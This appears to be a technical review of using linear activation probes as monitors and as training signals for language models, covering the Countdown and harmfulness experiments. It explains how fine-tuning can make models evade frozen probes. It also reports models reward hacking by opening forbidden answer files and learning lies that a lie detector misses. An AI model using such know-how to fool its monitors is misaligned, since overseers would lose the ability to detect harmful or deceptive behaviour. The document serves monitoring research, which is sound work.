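# Robustness of linear probes to optimisation pressure during fine-tuning

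## Linear probes and their use as a training signal

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as harmfulness or deception, from a neural network's internal activations. Researchers first used probes to study what a network represents. AI developers now also use them to monitor deployed language models, and some researchers use a probe's score to train the model it monitors. This training can improve the model's behaviour, but it can also leave the behaviour unchanged and make the probe unreliable.

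### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the current vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The model then converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

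An activation, written h, is the vector at one token and one layer. Probing assumes that many high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space, so that activations from text with the concept lie further along some direction than activations from text without it. This is a working hypothesis with known exceptions. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which some features took up more than one dimension, and another case in which over 800 mutually perpendicular directions each made a model write code. Still, a single direction works well for a surprising range of concepts.

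### Fitting a probe

A linear probe scores an activation with the formula

z = w·h + b

where w is the probe direction, a vector with one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A high z means that the activation lies far along w.

Finding w and b requires labelled examples. For the harmfulness probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers from ETH Zurich and Tübingen ran 750 harmful and 750 benign completions (texts a model writes in answer to a prompt) through the model. They collected the activations at one layer and gave every token the label of its whole completion. Then they chose the w and b that minimise a hinge loss, which is zero for a token whose score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1 and otherwise grows linearly with the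 shortfall. These labels are crude, since even a comma in a bomb recipe is labelled harmful. With enough tokens, the labelling errors largely average out in w, but the score of any single token remains noisy.

Linear probes can also be fitted in other ways. Many developers use logistic regression, which passes z through a sigmoid function to get a probability between 0 and 1 and penalises confident mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler method, the difference of means, which needs no optimisation. They took the average activation in testing contexts, subtracted the average activation in deployment contexts, and rescaled the resulting direction to a standard length.

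Anyone training a probe also has to choose which layer it reads from. Nguyen and colleagues fitted probes at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. The probes at layers 23 and 24 performed best.

### From token scores to a decision

A monitor usually has to judge a whole prompt or answer, so it must combine the token scores. The simplest method is to average them, which for a linear probe is equivalent to scoring the average activation. Averaging fails on long inputs because thousands of harmless tokens outweigh a few dangerous sentences. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a moving average in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. At each token, they added half the new score to half the previous average, and they used the highest value reached anywhere in the text as the overall score.

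The last step is to set the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag. Zero is the natural threshold for a hinge-loss probe, but developers often tune it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) chose the threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a threshold on one dataset and applied it unchanged to all the others, which is closer to what happens to a probe whose model later changes.

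Research papers mostly report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The evaluation-awareness probe that Nguyen and colleagues took forward reached 0.816, against 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that looked only at prompt length. Those comparisons are worth having, because a probe can easily pick up some surface feature that happens to accompany the concept. (They chose the layer on the same dataset that gave the 0.816, so the figure is probably a little flattering.)

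AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. Suppose a probe gives three harmful texts the scores 1, 2 and 3 and three benign texts −1, −2 and −3. Every harmful text scores higher than every benign one, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of zero separates the two groups exactly. If fine-tuning then lowers all six scores by 4, their order doesn't change and the AUROC is still 1, but every score is now below zero, so the probe detects none of the harmful texts at the old threshold.

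A paper can correctly report that a probe still separates the classes after training, even though the deployed monitor built on it no longer flags anything. A developer could repair the monitor by choosing a new threshold, but only after noticing that the probe's scores have shifted and collecting labelled examples from the fine-tuned model.

A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the false-alarm rates that matter for deployment. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged (the false-alarm rate) as the threshold varies. Thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 0.1% cover a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so together they can add at most 0.001 to the area. A service with millions of users has to operate at roughly those rates. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic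 scale and measured the area between 0.1% and 10%.

### Probes as monitors

Developers deploy probes mainly because they cost little to run. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the bill if that model is about as capable as the first, as Kramár and colleagues note. A probe reuses activations the model already computes and adds little more than a dot product per token. Their best probes, somewhat more elaborate than linear ones, matched prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has deployed probes of this family in Gemini. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a linear probe in front of a stronger second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier model. The first stage can only pass a conversation on to the second, so its false alarms use extra computation but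 do not themselves cause refusals. The whole system used about a fortieth of the computation of their baseline classifier and flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

AI developers now routinely use probes to monitor model traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe on the model's activations that screens all traffic for cybersecurity content. The probe passes what it flags to a trained language-model classifier, and the system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's internal traffic with activation probes as the bottom layer and a model-based reviewer above them.

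Probes can also detect things that a model's output may not show. For example, asking a model whether it is being tested tells it that it probably is, whereas a probe can look for evaluation awareness in the activations without asking. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live traffic, includes examples of probing for whether a model treats a statement as true and whether a model with a hidden backdoor is about to act on it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding fits the rest of this literature.

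### The forms of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller and more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token in them. The developer can also add to the loss any differentiable quantity computed from the model, such as a probe score.

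Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and needs no separate model to predict human ratings. Researchers can use a probe to choose which answer in each pair counts as preferred.

In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. The method doesn't need to differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from any source, including a probe or a program that runs tests.

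All of these can use low-rank adapters (LoRA). The developer freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model exactly.

Finally, most set-ups include a KL anchor, a penalty on how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities move from the starting model's. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at each position of a text is

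KL(p_base ‖ p_θ) = Σ p_base(v) · log [ p_base(v) / p_θ(v) ]

summed over all possible next tokens v, where p_base belongs to the starting model and p_θ to the model in training. The value is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The developer multiplies it by a strength β and adds it to the loss. (Reinforcement learning often uses the divergence in the other direction, computed on the model's own samples.) It matters a good deal which text the anchor covers. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers computed theirs on answers to benign instructions, which protects general ability and leaves the model free to change its answers to harmful requests. And the anchor binds output probabilities only. Activations at a middle layer can move a long way without much penalty if later layers compensate.

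### From monitor to training signal

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2016 used linear classifiers to find what information was available at each layer of a frozen network. From 2023 onwards, researchers turned this diagnostic into a safety monitor. Soon after, they began using a probe's score to shape a model's behaviour. An early example is *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024).

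Sycophancy is agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Human raters tend to like agreement, so a reward model (a network trained to predict their ratings) learns to give higher scores to sycophantic answers. Papadatos and Freedman fitted a probe on the activations of such a reward model and subtracted its sycophancy score S from the ordinary reward R, giving R − λS. They set λ so that the penalty varied across answers about three quarters as much as the reward did. A separate chat model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and they selected the comment with the highest penalised reward. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they measured how often the feedback became more positive when the user professed to like the poem and how often it did when the user professed to dislike it. As the number of candidates grew, the gap between these two rates widened under the ordinary reward but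 shrank under the penalised reward.

That result is encouraging, but the test is a weak one. Picking the best of 32 answers changes no weights in the chat model or the reward model, so it could not change the activations for a given text. It could only favour text that scored well. The result does not show how the probe behaves once training changes the network it reads.

One reason to use probes as a training signal is that ordinary training rewards answers that look right, and a capable model may produce such answers during training but behave differently elsewhere. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* argues that this superficial compliance could be harder to sustain if the objective applies to the model's internals. Probes are also practical, since a small labelled dataset is enough to fit one, and the probe can then penalise a habit that human raters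 overlook or even like.

Using a probe as a training signal runs into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. If a harmfulness probe's average score falls during fine-tuning, the model may have stopped writing harmful answers, or it may write the same answers as before with activations that now lie on the other side of the probe's boundary. The second outcome is geometrically easy to reach, because an activation has to move only along the probe's weight vector w to take its score from +2 to −1. In Llama 3 8B, information about harmfulness can remain unchanged in the 4,095 directions perpendicular to w.

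Probes tolerate accidental change. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that running the same model at another batch size or numerical precision did not harm probes that read a fixed prompt. The resulting noise was small and had no systematic direction. When a model is trained against a probe, the loss instead rewards movement along one particular direction at every step.

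The probe's score alone does not show whether training has improved the model's behaviour or taught the model to evade the probe. To find out, a developer needs to check behaviour without using the probe, for example by having a separate judge read the answers. Mistaking evasion for improvement does more harm than wasting a training run, since the same probe may be used to monitor the deployed model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended. A model that has learned to evade the probe behaves no better than before and is less monitorable, which is why some researchers hold that developers should never train on interpretability tools.

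## How a probe's score changes the model

Training against a probe can favour different text or only different activations, depending largely on whether gradients flow through the probe's score, which is set by one line of code.

### The two terms of the gradient

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from Goodfire, write the penalty as an expected cost over the texts a model generates. Given a prompt, a model with parameters θ writes a text τ with probability π_θ(τ). The probe scores the activation at each token t as z_t = w·h_t + b, and some function converts each score into a cost of zero or more. Adding the costs over the tokens gives the cost of the whole text, C(τ, θ). It depends on θ as well as on τ, because the model in training also computes the activations. The expected cost is

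J(θ) = Σ π_θ(τ) · C(τ, θ)

summed over all possible texts τ. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ C(τ, θ) · ∇π_θ(τ) + Σ π_θ(τ) · ∇C(τ, θ)

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so training has to estimate these sums from samples. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, both turn into averages over texts that the model actually writes:

∇J = E[ C(τ, θ) · ∇log π_θ(τ) ] + E[ ∇C(τ, θ) ]

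The first, the policy-gradient term, multiplies each text's penalty by the gradient of that text's log-probability, so a descent step makes heavily penalised texts less likely. The second, which can be called the activation term, holds the text fixed and changes the penalty the probe assigns to it.

Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability 0.6 and harmlessly otherwise, and the probe-based penalty is 2 for the harmful answer and 0 for the harmless one. The expected penalty is 1.2. Training can halve it by making the harmful answer half as likely, or by reducing that answer's penalty from 2 to 1 without making it any less likely.

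The formula predates probe training. Schulman, Heess and colleagues derived it in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) for any cost that depends on the parameters both directly and through random samples. They also noted that gradients that use the derivative of the cost tend to have less noisy estimates than policy gradients, which don't need that derivative. This is presumably part of their appeal for training on a probe, since the derivative gives a direction at every token, while a reward gives one number for a whole answer.

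When the score is attached, the gradient includes the activation term. The developer detaches the score by setting the software to treat it as a constant, which removes that term and leaves the policy gradient.

### Attached scores push along the probe direction

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses an attached score. In the paper's harmfulness experiments, the model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts at each step. For a single linear probe, the loss is the average of max(0, 1 + z_t) over all N answer tokens, where z_t is the probe's score on token t, so every token that scores above −1 is penalised.

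The gradient of this loss with respect to the activation h_t is w/N if z_t is above −1, and zero otherwise. Gradient descent therefore pushes every activation with a score above −1 along −w, by the same amount whatever the text. For example, a line of a bomb recipe with a score of 2 and a comma in a chicken recipe with a score of −0.5 get the same push.

Training cannot edit activations directly, of course. It changes weights, and the weights are shared by all tokens:

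gradient for θ = (1/N) Σ (∂h_t/∂θ)ᵀ w

summed over the violating tokens. Any weight change that shifts activations in general along −w lowers the loss on all of these tokens at once, so their contributions reinforce one another. Removing the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests takes a more specific change. With a frozen probe, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found the general shift: harmful and benign activations moved together along −w and remained separable from each other.

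For a linear probe, the gradient of any differentiable penalty on the score is a multiple of w, and the choice of penalty affects only that multiple. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, added λp to the ordinary next-token loss, where p is the toxicity probability that a frozen logistic probe assigns to the average activation. The gradient of this penalty with respect to the average activation is λp(1 − p)w. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the push is weak on the text that the probe scores as most likely to be toxic.

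Attached training can still change what the model writes, because later layers take the shifted activations as input and compute different token probabilities. The loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes* scores answers the model has already written and contains only the activation term, although Fel and colleagues class the method among those that keep both terms. The paper's harmfulness probe reads layer 19, so the probe loss sends no gradient to the layers above it. The adapters in those layers are trained only by the KL anchor, which covers benign text. Any improvement in behaviour must therefore come indirectly, through the effect of the altered activations on the text that follows.

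### Detached scores choose between texts

Reinforcement learning normally uses the score as a number and nothing else. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task, or rollouts, and both earn a task reward of 1. The probe gives the first a score of 0.9 and the second 0.1. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the rewards become

1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95

The two rollouts' rewards, 0.55 and 0.95, have a mean of 0.75, so their advantages (reward minus mean) are −0.2 and +0.2. The update multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by its advantage, which makes the first rollout's tokens less likely and the second's more likely.

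The probe direction w does not appear in this update. The update would be identical if a human rater had supplied the scores 0.9 and 0.1. Policy-gradient methods do not differentiate the reward, so a probe penalty in the reward supplies no direct gradient towards writing the same text with different activations. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues make this argument formally in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026).

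The example also shows how strongly a probe can affect training when task rewards tie. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group. Common versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantages above then become −1 and +1, as they would if the probe scores had been 0.51 and 0.49. A trivial difference between two scores therefore produces as large an update as a big difference would, and lowering the penalty weight does not make the update smaller.

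Detaching also changes what training optimises, because when the reward depends on θ, the policy-gradient term alone is not the gradient of the expected reward. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) shows the danger in a case that doesn't involve probes. The reward for choosing an answer measures how well the model's probability for that answer forecast whether it was correct. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and two wrong answers 0.3 and 0.2. Under the Brier score (here, one minus the squared forecasting error), the right answer earns 0.75 and the wrong ones 0.91 and 0.96, since a low probability on a wrong answer is a good forecast. With the reward detached, training reinforces the wrong answers. With a probe penalty, developers usually want to drop the missing term, but doing so still changes the objective.

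### Preference labels chosen by a probe

A probe that labels preference data is detached too, and usually at a greater distance. For their second method, Wehner and Fritz had the starting model write five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The probe scored the average activation of each response. The response with the lowest toxicity probability became the preferred answer and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. DPO then minimised

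−log σ( β · [ log π_θ(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π_θ(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, π_ref is the starting model, σ is the sigmoid function and β controls how strongly the loss holds the model to its starting point. The probe's score does not appear in this loss. It has already done its work in deciding which answer is called y⁺. Because the starting model supplied all the activations before training began, nothing that happens to the model's activations later can alter a label.

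A model can learn to evade a probe that is used only to label its training data. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), simulated raters preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time if a probe had missed the lie, and mostly rejected lies that the probe had caught. For GRPO, a reward model learned from these labels and then scored new answers, so the probe affected the policy only indirectly. Some GRPO runs still ended with a model that lied in more than 85% of its answers and evaded the probe. Cundy and Gleave measured this by applying the probe to the original model's activations, so altered activations in the trained model cannot explain the evasion. The model had found lies that the probe missed. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers and does no exploring, that figure stayed below 25% at realistic detection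 rates.

### What detaching leaves open

Activations change during fine-tuning even when no gradient flows through the probe's score, because each update that makes some texts more likely changes weights that also produce the activations the probe reads at the next update. Fine-tuning can therefore make a probe outdated even when the loss doesn't include the probe. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) followed 40 LoRA runs on harmless data across eight models. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, the median frozen probe kept half of its original separation between the classes after 25 steps (200 training examples) and 45% by the end of training, so most of the loss occurred in those first steps. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) also found that frozen probes lost accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning,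 and that retraining them on the new activations recovered most of the loss. A detached penalty does not prevent this drift, and some reinforcement-learning experiments have found drift under reward penalties too.

Training against a probe can also select a plan that already evades it. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) considers a system with two deceptive plans already available, one that triggers a deception probe and one that does not. The system has a brain-like design, with separate parts for beliefs and desires. The probe reads the beliefs, which reward does not directly train, so no learning gradient creates the undetected plan or pushes the beliefs towards it. But if that plan already exists, it earns more reward than the one that triggers the probe. A language model lacks even this separation, because the policy gradient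 updates the same weights that produce the probed activations.

Selection can act on weights as well as on texts. Suppose an update accidentally lowers the probe's score on rollouts that cheat. The penalty for cheating is now smaller, so later updates will favour cheating if it increases reward. An accidental rise in the score would increase the penalty. Cheating can therefore survive even though no gradient directly optimises for a lower probe score. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the lowest probe score adds the same kind of selection pressure by hand.

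How much protection detaching gives in practice is therefore an empirical question, and Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) lists it as open. A commenter on the post guessed that reinforcement learning might do wider damage, because a model that learns to keep its thinking from triggering one probe may also evade others, whereas gradients through a particular probe will mostly break that probe.

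### The Countdown experiment

Fel and colleagues compared attached and detached scores on the same task. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on an interactive version of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model reads the numbers from a file and submits arithmetic expressions. Its prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. The exact target is in a second file, target.txt, which the prompt forbids the model from opening.

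A solution on the nth attempt earns 0.8 + 0.2/n and failure earns nothing, so the task reward does not depend on how the model learned the target. The model can earn the full reward of 1 by opening the forbidden file or by first guessing the lowest number in the interval, which is always the target, though the prompt does not mention this. The paper reports a peek rate, the share of rollouts that open the file, and an honest solve rate, the share that reach the target without opening it. The label "honest" is slightly too broad, because it also covers rollouts in which the model has spotted the pattern in the intervals.

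The penalty used a direction at layer 19. One version used the direction of a logistic probe, fitted on the starting model's rollouts at the tokens where it made permitted or forbidden tool calls. The other used a difference of means between correct and cheating solutions to general software tasks. The score of a rollout was its highest value at any token. Within each group of 32 rollouts, Fel and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then subtracted 0.4 times the result from the reward.

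They also shrank the penalty in groups whose task rewards varied less than at the start of training, down to zero where all rewards were equal. Under this rule, the two tied rollouts in the worked example would produce no update. This removes the problem of trivial differences between scores, but it also means the penalty has no effect in a group where every rollout peeks and solves the puzzle at once, so it has to work early, while some rollouts still fail.

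Fel and colleagues computed the score in three ways: on the activations of the model being trained with the score detached, on the same activations with it attached, and on the activations of a separate frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, as it processed the rollouts. For comparison, they ran ordinary GRPO, a penalty along a random direction, and a filter that discarded rollouts in which the model peeked. They ran each design three times for 150 updates, with 512 rollouts per update.

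Under ordinary GRPO, peeking rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates and honest solving fell to zero. All the designs that used a meaningful direction suppressed peeking within about ten updates and reached honest solve rates of 96% to 98%. The random direction did no better than ordinary GRPO, so penalising the activations does not by itself explain the improvement. The filter worked in only one run out of three.

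Attached and detached scores did equally well on behaviour, but they affected the original probe differently. Every ten updates, Fel and colleagues ran the current model over a fixed set of rollouts written by the starting model, and applied the original probe to the activations. Because the text stayed the same, any change in the result came from representation drift. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes, with 0.5 for guessing) started at 0.98. With attached scores it fell to 0.57 by update 150, little better than guessing, while with the other designs it ended between 0.87 and 0.90. Probes refitted on the trained models reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

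Attached training removed the bad behaviour and broke the probe in the same run, so a broken probe does not always mean, as is usually feared, that the behaviour persists. The two-term gradient suggests an explanation. The policy gradient could have discouraged peeking while the activation term moved the representation of a forbidden call away from the original probe. A developer who checked only the behaviour would have seen no problem and deployed a monitor that no longer worked.

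The result also bears, but only partly, on the commenter's guess about whether other existing probes would fail. New linear probes could still detect the concept after detached training, so some linear direction still works, but refitting does not test whether the existing probes do.

The representation also changed when scores were detached. Fel and colleagues measured the cosine between the original probe direction and the refitted one, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.53 (about 58 degrees) with attached scores and between 0.65 and 0.75 (about 49 to 41 degrees) with the other designs. The ordering fits the accuracy figures, but I would not rely on the angles themselves.

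 Wehner and Fritz found low cosine similarity even between probes fitted on different samples from the same model.

Fel and colleagues also tested the trained models on 512 chess puzzles without training them on chess. The prompt again forbade the model to open a file, which this time contained the best move. The starting model peeked in 30% of episodes and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it peeked in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The models trained with a penalty along a meaningful direction peeked in at most 0.4% of episodes. They solved 48% to 60% honestly when the score came from their own activations and 71% when it came from the frozen model.

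Part of that gain follows from the definition of an honest solve, which excludes any episode with peeking. The starting model solved about 37% of the episodes in which it did not peek, so the penalised models still did better. The transfer is narrow, however, because in both tasks the model can peek at a forbidden file that holds the answer. The frozen model's advantage is also hard to interpret, because it was a different and much larger model than the one being trained. Its 0.71 may be due as much to a better reading of the rollouts as to its fixed weights.

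## Frozen and re-estimated probes compared

In the Countdown runs, the probe direction stayed fixed while a task reward taught the model the game. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses no task reward, so only the attached probe score pushes the model to change its behaviour. Its experiments compare frozen probes with probes re-estimated as the model changes. Models trained against frozen probes soon scored well on the probe but continued to answer harmful requests. Training against re-estimated probes sharply reduced harmful answers, though many of the new answers were evasive or garbled and hardly any were refusals.

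### The training loop

One step of a harmfulness run goes like this:

1. The model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts, in up to 256 tokens each.
2. The probe scores the layer-19 activation of every answer token.
3. The loss averages a hinge penalty over these N tokens and adds the KL anchor: L = (1/N) Σ max(0, 1 + z_t) + β · KL.
4. One gradient step changes the model's low-rank adapters. The probe's weights stay as they are.
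5. Unless the probe is frozen, the researchers run their labelled texts through the changed model and fit the probe again on the new activations.

The hinge loss has zero gradient for a token once its score reaches −1. The researchers also tried binary cross-entropy, whose gradient never quite reaches zero, and got nearly the same trade-off between safety and ability.

The KL anchor uses 16 exchanges per step from a fixed pool of 1,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Its strength β is 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama. Every layer has adapters of rank 64. A run lasts 50 steps, so the model trains on only 800 of its own answers.

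Refitting the probe needs no new labels because it uses the same texts as the first fit, from the public BeaverTails dataset, and only their activations change. But the penalty is applied to new, unlabelled answers, so the probe can be accurate on the BeaverTails texts and still misclassify those answers.

### Three regimes

The regimes differ only in the fifth step, which is skipped for a frozen probe. A continued probe is trained from its current weights for 2,000 steps after every model update. A restarted probe is refitted from scratch for 5,000 steps, as in the initial fit. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026), an earlier workshop paper from the same project, compared the same three regimes on harmfulness. It also found that both kinds of re-estimated probe reduced harmful compliance, while frozen probes left the answers largely harmful.

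Continued and restarted linear probes should end up with nearly the same w and b, given enough training steps. The hinge loss of a linear probe is convex, so different starting points can't leave the fits stuck in separate local minima.

### Models and measures

To test whether probes can instil safe behaviour, the researchers used two models that lacked it. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 has no moderation mechanism. Llama 3 8B Instruct had undergone abliteration, a procedure that estimates the direction behind a model's refusals and removes it, leaving a model that complies with most harmful requests. For honesty, they used an unmodified Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers. The honesty probes read 16 layers (20 to 35) instead of one. They learned from examples of a model lying on instruction, and training lasted 30 steps.

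The Zurich and Tübingen researchers measured harmfulness without the probe, using StrongREJECT, in which a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how much harmful help an answer gives. They tracked this score on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. They measured utility as the average performance on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following explicit instructions (IFEval), relative to the starting model. From each run, they kept the step with the lowest harmfulness among those that retained 95% of the starting utility, and tested the model from that step on 40 new prompts from ClearHarm.

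The 95% rule is imprecise because the three benchmarks had only 285, 100 and 100 questions. By a rough calculation, the sampling error of the average score is about as large as the rule's 5% allowance.

### What changed in behaviour

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the JailbreakBench score stayed above 0.40, for both models and every type of probe. Re-estimated probes brought it far lower. The selected checkpoints of the single linear probe scored as follows on plain ClearHarm requests (lower is safer):

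| Probe during training | Mistral 7B | Abliterated Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Continued | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Restarted | 0.09 | 0.10 |

These scores are noisy. In the paper's second evaluation of the same checkpoints on the same 40 prompts, the continued Llama run scored 0.35 instead of 0.22, and the restarted one scored 0.20 instead of 0.10. Differences this large make it pointless to rank continued against restarted probes, and their order also differs between the two models. The frozen Llama run scored 0.58 in the second evaluation, so the gap between frozen and re-estimated probes remains.

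Fel and colleagues reran the comparison and found the same difference. On JailbreakBench, their frozen probe stalled between 0.53 and 0.62, while a probe refitted after every update reached 0.05 to 0.07 by step 50. At that point, however, the models answered only 36% to 52% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. In the original paper, by contrast, the selected checkpoints refused at most 6% of XSTest's safe prompts.

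Some of this disagreement comes from what the two groups counted. The original evaluation looked for full and partial refusals, so it could miss rambling or empty replies to safe questions. Fel and colleagues counted questions answered. Their rerun is not exact, because they also took their figure from the last step and used 32 harmful prompts per step instead of eight of each kind. Still, no Mistral run at the original penalty strength or above had a checkpoint that both kept 95% of utility and answered 80% of the safe prompts. Weaker penalties did produce checkpoints that met both requirements, with harmfulness between 0.16 and 0.30. The very low scores on Mistral thus seem to come with a loss of usefulness that the original benchmarks barely detect.

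Those benchmarks do show a hint of it. In the continued Mistral run, the average held up because a gain in mathematics (0.39 to 0.43) offset a loss in instruction following (0.45 to 0.39). Instruction following also fell on Llama, from 0.58 to 0.51.

The honesty results come from MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's belief without pressure, then pressures the model to say something else. An answer under pressure counts as honest if it does not contradict the stated belief. Training against a continued linear probe raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0.47 to 0.63, and training against sets of 16 probes raised it to 0.70 and 0.75, with utility about unchanged. In one example, the starting model invented whistleblowers to support the claim that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed. One trained model replied that there was no credible evidence for this and described the fossils.

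With only 100 MASK prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05. The researchers also used those prompts to pick the most honest of up to 30 steps, which inflates the result slightly. A rise of 0.16 is probably still real, but the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 is too small to rank them reliably. All of the honesty scores come from continued probes, so the evidence against frozen probes comes from the harmfulness results.

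### Why a shift defeats only the frozen probe

A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong with a frozen probe. Let w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the score is the first coordinate. Suppose harmful texts have the average activation (2, 1) and benign texts (−2, −1). Their scores are +2 and −2, and the probe flags the harmful ones.

If fine-tuning then moves every activation by −4 along w, the harmful average becomes (−2, 1), with a score of −2, and the benign average becomes (−6, −1), with a score of −6. Both scores are below −1, so the hinge loss is zero for each, and a monitor with a threshold of zero flags nothing. But harmful texts still score 4 points above benign ones, so the ranking is unchanged and a threshold of −4 would restore the monitor completely.

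Alternatively, training could move the gap between the classes to the second axis, so that the averages become (−3, 2) and (−3, −2). The original probe then gives both classes an average score of −3. If the scores are spread similarly in both classes, the probe does about as well as chance at any threshold. A refitted probe with w = (0, 1) gives average scores of +2 and −2 and separates the classes well. Its direction is 90 degrees from the original, but the concept is as readable as before.

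Re-estimating the probe removes any benefit the model gains from the common shift. When all activations move by a vector c, the scores change by w·c, and the next fit subtracts the same amount from b. In the first case, the new probe keeps w = (1, 0) and sets b = 4. The scores return to +2 and −2, and a harmful answer that still resembles the labelled harmful texts again receives a penalty of 3. In the second case, the penalty acts along the new axis from the next step. The model can in principle rebuild the concept along another direction, so the speed of re-estimation matters.

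To keep its loss low, the model has to produce answers whose activations do not resemble those of the labelled harmful texts. It can do this by writing harmless answers. Writing text unlike anything in the labelled set may also work, because the probe was not trained on such text.

### How the activations moved

The Zurich and Tübingen researchers found a common shift with frozen probes, which fits the first case, at least early in training. As the runs went on, the average score of harmful completions crossed zero. The researchers also plotted Llama's activations over the first five steps, with w as one axis and the main remaining direction of variation as the other. In this plot, the two classes stayed separate while the activations shifted as a whole.

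A pure shift would not change the original probe's AUROC. In the rerun by Fel and colleagues, it fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, and it fell as far with a frozen probe as with a re-estimated one. Refitted probes recovered an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. So by then much of the gap between the classes no longer lay along w, as in the second case, and a new threshold would not have repaired the monitor. The plots are consistent with this, because they show the classes separated in a plane, and classes can be separated in a plane while overlapping along one of its axes.

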